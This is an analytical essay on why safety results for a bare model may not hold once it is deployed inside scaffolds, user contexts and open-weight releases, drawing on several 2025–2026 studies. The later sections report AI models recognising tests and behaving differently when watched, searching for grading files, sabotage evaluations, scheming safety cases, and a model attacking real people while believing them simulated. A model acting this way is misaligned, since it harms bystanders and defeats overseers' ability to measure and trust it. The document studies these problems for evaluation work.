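Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, express the argument as an equation:

*B* = *f*(*M*, *S*, *C*)

*B* is the deployed system's behavior, *M* the model's weights (its trained parameters), *S* the scaffold and *C* the deployment context. Two hypothetical clinical deployments use the same model. The first passes a clinician's question straight to the model and returns its first answer. The second has a scaffold that makes the model ask about the patient's history, current medications and allergies before it recommends anything. When asked about a drug interaction, the first deployment answers the question as worded, while the second makes no recommendation until it has the missing facts.

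The two behave differently, but *M* is identical in both, so any test of *M* alone gives the same result. Statisticians call a quantity non-identifiable when the available data are compatible with more than one value. *B* is non-identifiable from *M* unless *S* and *C* are fixed or make no difference, and Vishwarupe and colleagues point out that neither is usually true in practice.

The equation also shows that the argument's second premise needs a small correction. Nobody can observe the weights' behavior without a prompt and a way of running the model, so a benchmark measures *f*(*M*, *S*₀, *C*₀), where *S*₀ and *C*₀ are the tester's own scaffold and context. A benchmark is in effect another deployment, usually an atypical one. This slightly strengthens the case against a context-free score, because the score already depends on a context that its readers may overlook.

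### Can tests set a limit?

The formal argument proves that a model's test results do not determine how a deployed system will behave. But certification requires only an upper bound on the system's rate of harm, not an exact prediction of its behavior.

Suppose a regulator allows at most 1% of sessions to be harmful. One model produces harmful sessions 0.1% of the time in a law firm's document search and 4% of the time in a companion app. No single score for the model can equal both rates. Suppose someone then proves that the rate stays at or below 0.5% in every deployment where a company's adult employees search its documents and the model has no tools for acting on the outside world. The proof certifies every deployment in that class, including future ones. The companion app is outside the class, so its 4% rate does not contradict the proof.

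Let *h*(*M*, *S*, *C*) be the share of harmful sessions when model *M* runs with scaffold *S* in context *C*, and let *K* be a class of scaffold and context pairs. Certifying *M* for *K* requires that *h*(*M*, *S*, *C*) ≤ 1% for every pair (*S*, *C*) in *K*. Under the two premises, *h* varies with *S* and *C*, but it could still stay at or below 1% throughout *K*, so the conclusion does not follow. The premises do rule out a certificate based on a single score that doesn't specify *K*.

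Such a bound is very hard to establish by testing. A tester who sees no harm in one deployment needs 598 sessions to be 95% confident that the true rate of harm is below 0.5%, because 0.995 to the power of 598 is just under 0.05. Ten prompts, ten sets of tools and ten kinds of user make 1,000 deployments. To be 95% confident about all of them, using the standard Bonferroni correction, the tester needs 1,976 harmless sessions in each, or almost two million in total. Even this assumes that the test sessions resemble real ones, and it covers only the deployments on the list, while an attacker will look for one that was left out.

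Showing that a model lacks a dangerous ability would remove the need to test for that danger in every setting. For example, a small model that can only transcribe speech will not design malware under any prompt. In *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025) discuss this "inability" argument, which claims that a model cannot cause unacceptable outcomes in any realistic setting, but they doubt how strong it can be for general-purpose models. The evidence comes largely from red teams, who look for ways to make a model misbehave, so it depends on how skilled those teams are. No one understands the internal workings of such a model well enough to confirm the result.

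A scaffold can also enable a model to do a task it almost always fails. Suppose a model succeeds at a dangerous task once in 1,000 attempts. A tester who tries ten times has a 99% chance of seeing only failures. But if a scaffold can check each attempt automatically and try again, the chance of at least one success is 63% in 1,000 attempts and 99% in 5,000. So a claim that a model can't do a task depends on which scaffolds the testers tried, though it can still hold across many settings if the model fails by a wide margin.

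The scaffold, meaning the software around a model, sometimes sets better limits on what an agent can do than the model does. If the scaffold lets an agent read one folder and do nothing else, the agent can't delete an account, whichever model it runs. That kind of guarantee is easier to check than a claim about a model's abilities, but it holds only while someone trustworthy controls the scaffold.

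### When anyone can download the model

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, users can run the model on their own computers, out of reach of any central monitoring. They can also quickly remove its safeguards, as Forkast noted when Moonshot released Kimi K3. Defenses elsewhere, such as email scanners, still work. But any lasting safeguard from the developer has to be in the model itself, which is a good reason to work on model safety even if Narayanan and Kapoor are right that safety depends on context.

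Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro, the successor to Kimi K3, before publishing the weights. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that this reduced the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, so it now fails about twice as often. The change made the model less useful to attackers, but it still succeeds about four times out of five, while its predecessor scored only 33%.

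The comparison with Kimi K3 also shows a difficulty in certifying any open-weight model. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) explains that the two models share a base and differ mainly in the training that Moonshot added afterward. An evaluator who saw Kimi K3's 33% might have thought its hacking ability limited, but further training brought the same base to 90.5%. Few users have Moonshot's computing power, but anyone with the weights can train the model further. Even *M* is therefore not fixed for an open-weight model, and a bound has to cover the versions that others could make from it.

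### Certifying a part under written assumptions

Carmakers' suppliers face a milder form of this problem, because they often design parts before they know which vehicles will use them. The automotive safety standard ISO 26262 allows a supplier to treat such a part as a "safety element out of context". The supplier writes down assumptions about the vehicle, then designs and tests the part against them. The carmaker's engineers then check whether the assumptions are true of their vehicle. If one is false, they have to change the part or the vehicle, or redo the analysis. Under this procedure, Boeing could have used the tanker's record only after checking that each assumption behind it was true of the 737 MAX.

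McDermid and colleagues, who are safety engineers, find it difficult in practice to assess the safety of even hardware apart from its use. Their example is a flat electric motor for cars. A car might have a motor at each wheel, one on the rear axle and one at each front wheel, or motors driving only the rear wheels. The arrangement matters because the car loses power if a motor on an axle cuts out, but may be pulled sideways if a motor at a single wheel does. One of the three engineers advised on such a motor, and they report that analyzing all the possible arrangements was more complex than analyzing an actual design.

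They compare safety elements out of context to the tests that AI developers run on general-purpose models. They call work on such models "upstream" safety, because it assesses what a model can do before anyone has chosen an application. "Downstream" safety, the traditional kind, assesses a product where people will use it. For example, a humanoid robot in a care home needs limits on its force because it touches frail people. If the same robot works in a factory, the most important control may be a way for maintenance staff to switch off its autonomy before they approach.

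Upstream and downstream safety work currently fit together badly. Downstream engineers may aim for no more than one unsafe failure in a million hours of operation, while in tests of language models, tens of percent of attempts to get around their safeguards succeed. McDermid and colleagues say this looks very far from acceptable, but add that whether it is acceptable depends on the context of use, which upstream frameworks mostly leave out. They suggest that downstream engineers use upstream findings to decide what to ask about their own systems. For example, if tests show that a model does worse on data unlike its training data, the engineers of a self-driving car can ask whether road signs in Germany differ from those in France, and whether signs that look the same have the same meaning and size.

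A developer could similarly certify the clinical model that Vishwarupe and colleagues imagine, on the assumptions that the scaffold supplies the patient's medications and allergies, that a clinician reads every answer, and that the system cannot place orders itself. A hospital could check all three before switching the system on, and deployment A would fail the first. But nobody can check an assumption such as "no user intends harm" for a public chatbot with anonymous users. If the weights are public, nobody has to check any of the assumptions.

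## Do a model's safety results hold once it is deployed?

A safety score for a bare model doesn't show how the model will behave inside a product, where the difference could be large or negligible. To measure that difference, Gringras (2026) gave six leading models the same test questions directly and through three scaffolds in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, registering the hypotheses in advance and scoring 60,112 responses.

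The questions came from four benchmarks. Besides BBQ, the test for stereotyped answers, Gringras used TruthfulQA, which asks questions likely to draw popular misconceptions from a model. A third benchmark tests whether a model refuses harmful requests without also refusing harmless ones. In the fourth, which measures sycophancy, a user reveals an opinion before asking for the model's, and the safe answer is one that does not simply defer to the user.

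The first scaffold, ReAct, lets the model alternate between reasoning and simple tools such as a calculator. In the second, another copy of the model criticizes the draft answer, and the first copy may revise it once. In the third, map-reduce, the model splits a question into sub-questions, answers each in a separate call, and combines the results. Models gave safe answers 75.9% of the time when asked directly, 75.1% with ReAct and 75.0% with the critic. Both differences are within the 2 percentage points that Gringras had decided in advance to treat as practically equivalent. With map-reduce the rate fell to 68.6%, a drop of 7.3 points.

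Some individual changes were larger than these averages. The critic raised TruthfulQA scores by 4.1 points, but it cut accuracy from 84.9% to 67.9% on BBQ questions that come with a passage containing the answer. In a follow-up experiment, strong instructions to look for bias made models more likely to reply that the passage didn't contain the answer, even when it did. Map-reduce lowered the scores of DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 by about 15 points each, while those of Gemini 3 Pro and Llama 4 rose by just under one point.

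### Lost answer options

Three of the four benchmarks are multiple-choice. When models wrote sub-questions under map-reduce, they usually left out the answer options. Gringras recorded 423 of the separate calls and found options in only 8, although half of the original questions had them. The final call included the options again, and the model had to match the earlier free-form answers to them.

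Gringras then ran a version that added the options back to every call. The table shows the share of safe answers on 200 questions from BBQ and TruthfulQA.

| | Asked directly | Map-reduce | Map-reduce with options restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.5% | 78.5% | 93.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 88.0% | 73.0% | 79.0% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 84.5% | 67.0% | 78.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 81.0% | 50.5% | 70.5% |
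| Llama 4 Maverick | 79.0% | 71.5% | 71.5% |

Restoring the options recovered about 60% of the loss across the five models combined, nearly all of the loss for Opus, and none for Llama 4. The restored version also added an instruction to each call to consider the options, which may account for part of the recovery.

People rarely supply answer options when they use a product, so much of the measured drop would probably not occur in deployment. But the same scaffold could lose important information, such as an allergy that a patient mentions once in a long request. A multiple-choice benchmark can't measure how often that happens.

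A separate experiment compared multiple-choice and open-ended versions of 220 questions on five models. The models scored 4.8 points higher on the open-ended version of BBQ, 5.7 higher on TruthfulQA and 19.6 higher on sycophancy. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, they scored 9.2 points lower on the open-ended version. A program scored the multiple-choice answers and an AI model judged the open-ended ones, so the gaps reflect the difference in scoring as well as in format.

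If an evaluator tests a bare model with multiple-choice questions and the finished product with open-ended ones, the two scores could easily differ by 5 to 20 points even if the scaffold had no effect on the model. It would look as though the model's safety had failed to transfer, when the difference came only from the question format. Even the ranking of models can depend on the format. GPT-5.2 was the least sycophantic model on multiple-choice questions, while Opus 4.6 was the least sycophantic on open-ended ones.

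Question format doesn't explain all of the changes in scores. Under map-reduce, Opus 4.6's score for resisting sycophancy fell by 16.8 points while Llama 4's rose by 18.8 on the same questions. Both models had done better on open-ended questions than on multiple-choice ones, so removing the options should, if anything, have helped both. Nobody has yet explained why their scores moved in opposite directions. Averaged over all the models with sycophancy data, the change was only 0.4 points. Gringras also calculates that the choice of scaffold explains 0.5% of the variation in results, against 15.1% for the choice of benchmark, but opposite movements like these cancel out in such an average.

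Gringras built the testing software largely with Opus 4.6, one of the models tested. The map-reduce drop is 5.6 points when Opus is excluded from the results. The scaffolds were also simple, with no web search or outside data.

Encarnación, Behzad and colleagues (2026), in *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured*, gave GPT-5.3 Instant 401 questions from BBQ and SafetyBench, a multiple-choice safety test, through both the ChatGPT website and the programming interface (API), where most benchmark scores come from. Without web search, the website was 2.8 points less accurate on BBQ and 2.6 points less accurate on SafetyBench, though only the second gap was statistically significant. Turning on search lowered accuracy in every case. On SafetyBench, it cut the API's accuracy from 88.5% to 80.6%, which left the website ahead. The differences are modest, but a customer who turned on search would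 have had no reason to expect them from the published score.

### The same scaffold with different models

Vishwarupe and colleagues, who made the formal argument that behavior depends on model, scaffold and context together, also ran two studies. In the first, two trained coders examined 16 benchmarks, including TruthfulQA and SafetyBench, for eight features of working with a user. None of the benchmarks scores whether a model helps users check its answers, for instance by stating its assumptions or how sure it is. Only one gives even partial credit for letting users steer how the model reaches an answer. The eight features come from research on human-computer interaction, and Vishwarupe and colleagues accept that another tradition would have produced a different list.

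The second study tested whether a scaffold can supply what the benchmarks don't measure. The researchers gave three models 15 medical, legal and technical requests under each of four sets of standing instructions, which produced 180 transcripts. One set included an instruction to help users verify the model's answer. Two coders who did not know which instructions a model had received rated that help from 0 to 2. The table shows the averages for the 12 requests that left out important details.

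| | Plain chatbot | Told to support checking |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.42 | 2.00 |
| GPT-4o | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 1.25 | 0.50 |

The instructions raised Claude's rating to the maximum on every request but did not change GPT-4o's average. Llama scored lower with them, although its variation across the four scaffolds was not statistically significant. Each number comes from 12 transcripts, which is enough to establish a large effect like Claude's but not to rule out a small one for GPT-4o. The ratings also measure help with checking, not harm, and nobody tested whether users caught more mistakes. Still, the results show that companies that sell scaffolds can't promise a safeguard will work with whatever model a customer uses, just as a developer can't promise that a model will be safe in any scaffold.

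### Adding the user

The same answer can also be safe for one person and risky for another. In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) collected health and financial advice from GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. An AI judge rated each answer from 1 (highly dangerous) to 7 (exceptionally safe), once for a generic user and once for a user with a specific profile. Professionals wrote the profiles to represent low, medium and high vulnerability, based on factors such as debt, illness and isolation. Answers that scored about 5 for a generic user scored about 3 for highly vulnerable users. For users with low vulnerability, the generic rating was about right or slightly too cautious.

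Users might partly avoid this problem by describing their circumstances. When the researchers added up to five personal facts to each request, the ratings for highly vulnerable users rose to almost 4, but a gap of about one point remained. The researchers did not validate the AI judge against human experts, and it may score advice lower than it deserves when the prompt says the user is poor and ill. The direction of the effect is plausible, but the two-point gap is not an estimate of actual harm.

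Stronger evidence comes from a randomized study with real people, *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026). The study gave 1,298 UK adults medical scenarios written by doctors and asked them which conditions might be involved and what to do, from staying home to calling an ambulance. It randomly assigned them to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever they would normally use at home, which was mostly web search or their own knowledge.

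When the researchers gave the full scenarios directly to the models, the models named at least one relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right course of action 56.3% of the time. People using the same models named a relevant condition less than 34.5% of the time and chose the right course of action less than 44.2% of the time. They did worse than the control group at identifying conditions and no better at choosing what to do.

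The transcripts show that information got lost in both directions between users and models. The models named a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of the conversations, partly because users left out symptoms. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the user's first message was incomplete. Many users then left the right suggestion out of their final answer. They had reason to be unsure, since only 34% of the conditions the models suggested were correct. The models also gave inconsistent advice. When two users described the symptoms of a brain hemorrhage in very similar words, the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

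Neither of the usual substitutes for human testing would have predicted these results. The models' scores on medical exam questions about the same conditions were largely uncorrelated with how well people did using the models. When other AI models played the patients, they did better than the human participants, and their results were only weakly related to the human ones. The study is limited because the participants were not ill and all three models are now old. Newer models may ask better questions, but a higher exam score can't confirm this because it doesn't measure how people and models work together. As with the judges who received risk scores, the tool's accuracy was not a measure of the quality of the final decision.

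### When a model recognizes the test

A test is itself a context, and a model may recognize it. O'Brien's *Evaluation Awareness* explains that such a model could deliberately do badly on tests of dangerous skills or act more cooperative than it is. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, by Hobbhahn (2025) of Apollo Research, an organization that tests models for deception, describes models searching for files such as "grader.py" during tests and reasoning about what the grader wants. Hobbhahn also reports that covert harmful behavior rose when researchers removed a model's awareness that it was being tested and fell when they added it. This is better evidence than a model's remarks about tests because it shows that believing it is being tested changes what the model does.

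Hobbhahn puts the rate of test awareness at 1% to 2% for Claude Sonnet 3.7, and at 20.6% for experimental models trained with reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks for rewards. According to O'Brien, work by OpenAI, Anthropic and Apollo Research shows that leading models can already tell tests from real use with high reliability. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports more generally, in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening. However, a model that suspects it is being tested may not act on the suspicion. It might also suspect a test during ordinary work, in which case its behavior in tests could still be a fair guide to its behavior in deployment.

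The gap between a model's misbehavior rates in testing and in real use depends on how much more often it suspects a test during tests than during real use. Suppose it suspects a test in 95% of test sessions but only 10% of real ones, and misbehaves in 0.1% of sessions when it suspects a test and 2% when it doesn't. Testers would see misbehavior in about 0.2% of sessions, while the real rate would be about 1.8%, nine times as high. If it suspected a test equally often in both settings, the two rates would be the same. Testers can measure for themselves how often the model suspects a test during testing, but they need records of real use to estimate how often it does so there.

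One response is to make tests more realistic. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) had models work as research assistants in a simulated AI company to see whether they would sabotage safety research. They also examined whether the models could tell these scenarios from deployment. Another response is to examine the model's internal workings. Apollo Research (2026) argues that outside evaluators need access to these, partly because a model may recognize a test without mentioning it in its written reasoning.

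Models also mistake real situations for simulated ones. During one of AISI's cybersecurity tests in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test, by tampering with software they relied on. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues reran the situation in simulation (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). The model frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. The researchers therefore advise evaluators to count bad behavior in a test as important evidence even when the model says it thinks the situation is simulated. A developer can't dismiss such behavior by arguing that the model would act differently in the real world, because the model may not know when it is there.

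### What a safety case has to specify

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Engineers have long written them for aircraft and nuclear plants, which have clear boundaries and designs that rarely change. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* that a company using another firm's language model may not control when that model changes, so the system in the safety case may no longer be the one in use.

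Google DeepMind argued in a 2025 safety case that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro is unable to cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals its developer didn't intend. According to the safety case, a schemer would need both exceptional stealth and an understanding of its own situation, and tests suggest that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of them. Six reviewers spent about four person-months examining the case and published the results as *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026).

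The reviewers praised the clear structure and the thoughtful tests, which DeepMind had released for others to use. They also praised DeepMind for being unusually open about how its argument might fail, and for choosing to argue about what the model cannot do, which is easier than proving that the model's goals are good.

But they could not tell what the safety case covered. It doesn't specify whether "model" means only the language model or also its scaffold, memory, tools and guardrails. It applies to "internal deployment" but doesn't identify which teams would use the model, for what, or under whose oversight. Internal deployment could mean use by a few researchers or by all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees and runs Android, Chrome and Search.

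These omissions affect DeepMind's argument, which assumes that a model needs great stealth to cause severe harm under normal oversight. The reviewers cite two accidents as counterexamples. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, and in 2012 a software error cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million in 45 minutes. Neither accident involved stealth. The faulty software was in a position to do great damage, and ordinary checks failed to stop it. Because neither accident involved scheming, they don't show that a scheming model could manage without stealth, but they do show that the potential for harm depends on what a system can reach, a factor that DeepMind's safety case leaves out.

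The reviewers had little contact with DeepMind and could not establish whether the company had used the safety case to decide on deployment or had written it only as research. The missing details are a smaller fault in research, but a company that relied on the safety case for a decision would need to supply them.

### The EU's Code of Practice

The European Union's AI Act puts extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models could pose systemic risks. These companies can follow the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) to demonstrate compliance. According to the European Commission, its safety and security chapter concerns only the few companies with the most advanced models.

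The chapter applies to models, not to the systems built from them, but it asks companies to consider other software that might incorporate a model, as far as they can reasonably foresee it. This is a sensible compromise. A developer can foresee that customers will add web search or let a model run code, and can test those combinations. A hospital still has to check its own system, because the developer can't anticipate every hospital's order form.

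The *Code of Practice* also lets one model's assessment partly stand in for another's. Companies must normally have independent outside evaluators test a model. They may skip this if they can show the model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies, or if they can't find a qualified evaluator. The comparison takes into account benchmark scores and how alike the two models are. The *Overview of the Code of Practice* describes a similar exception to the duty to publish summaries of safety frameworks and model reports.

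The exemption saves needless work when a new model is a minor update of an old one, but two models may look alike in one setting and not in another. The overall safety scores of Mistral Large 2 and DeepSeek V3.2 are 2.7 points apart when Gringras questions the models directly and 11.7 points apart under map-reduce. The benchmarks behind these scores cover bias, truthfulness and similar traits, not the catastrophic risks that the Code mainly addresses, where the gap could be larger or smaller. A company that wants to use the exemption should compare the two models both on their own and in the scaffolds its customers are likely to use.
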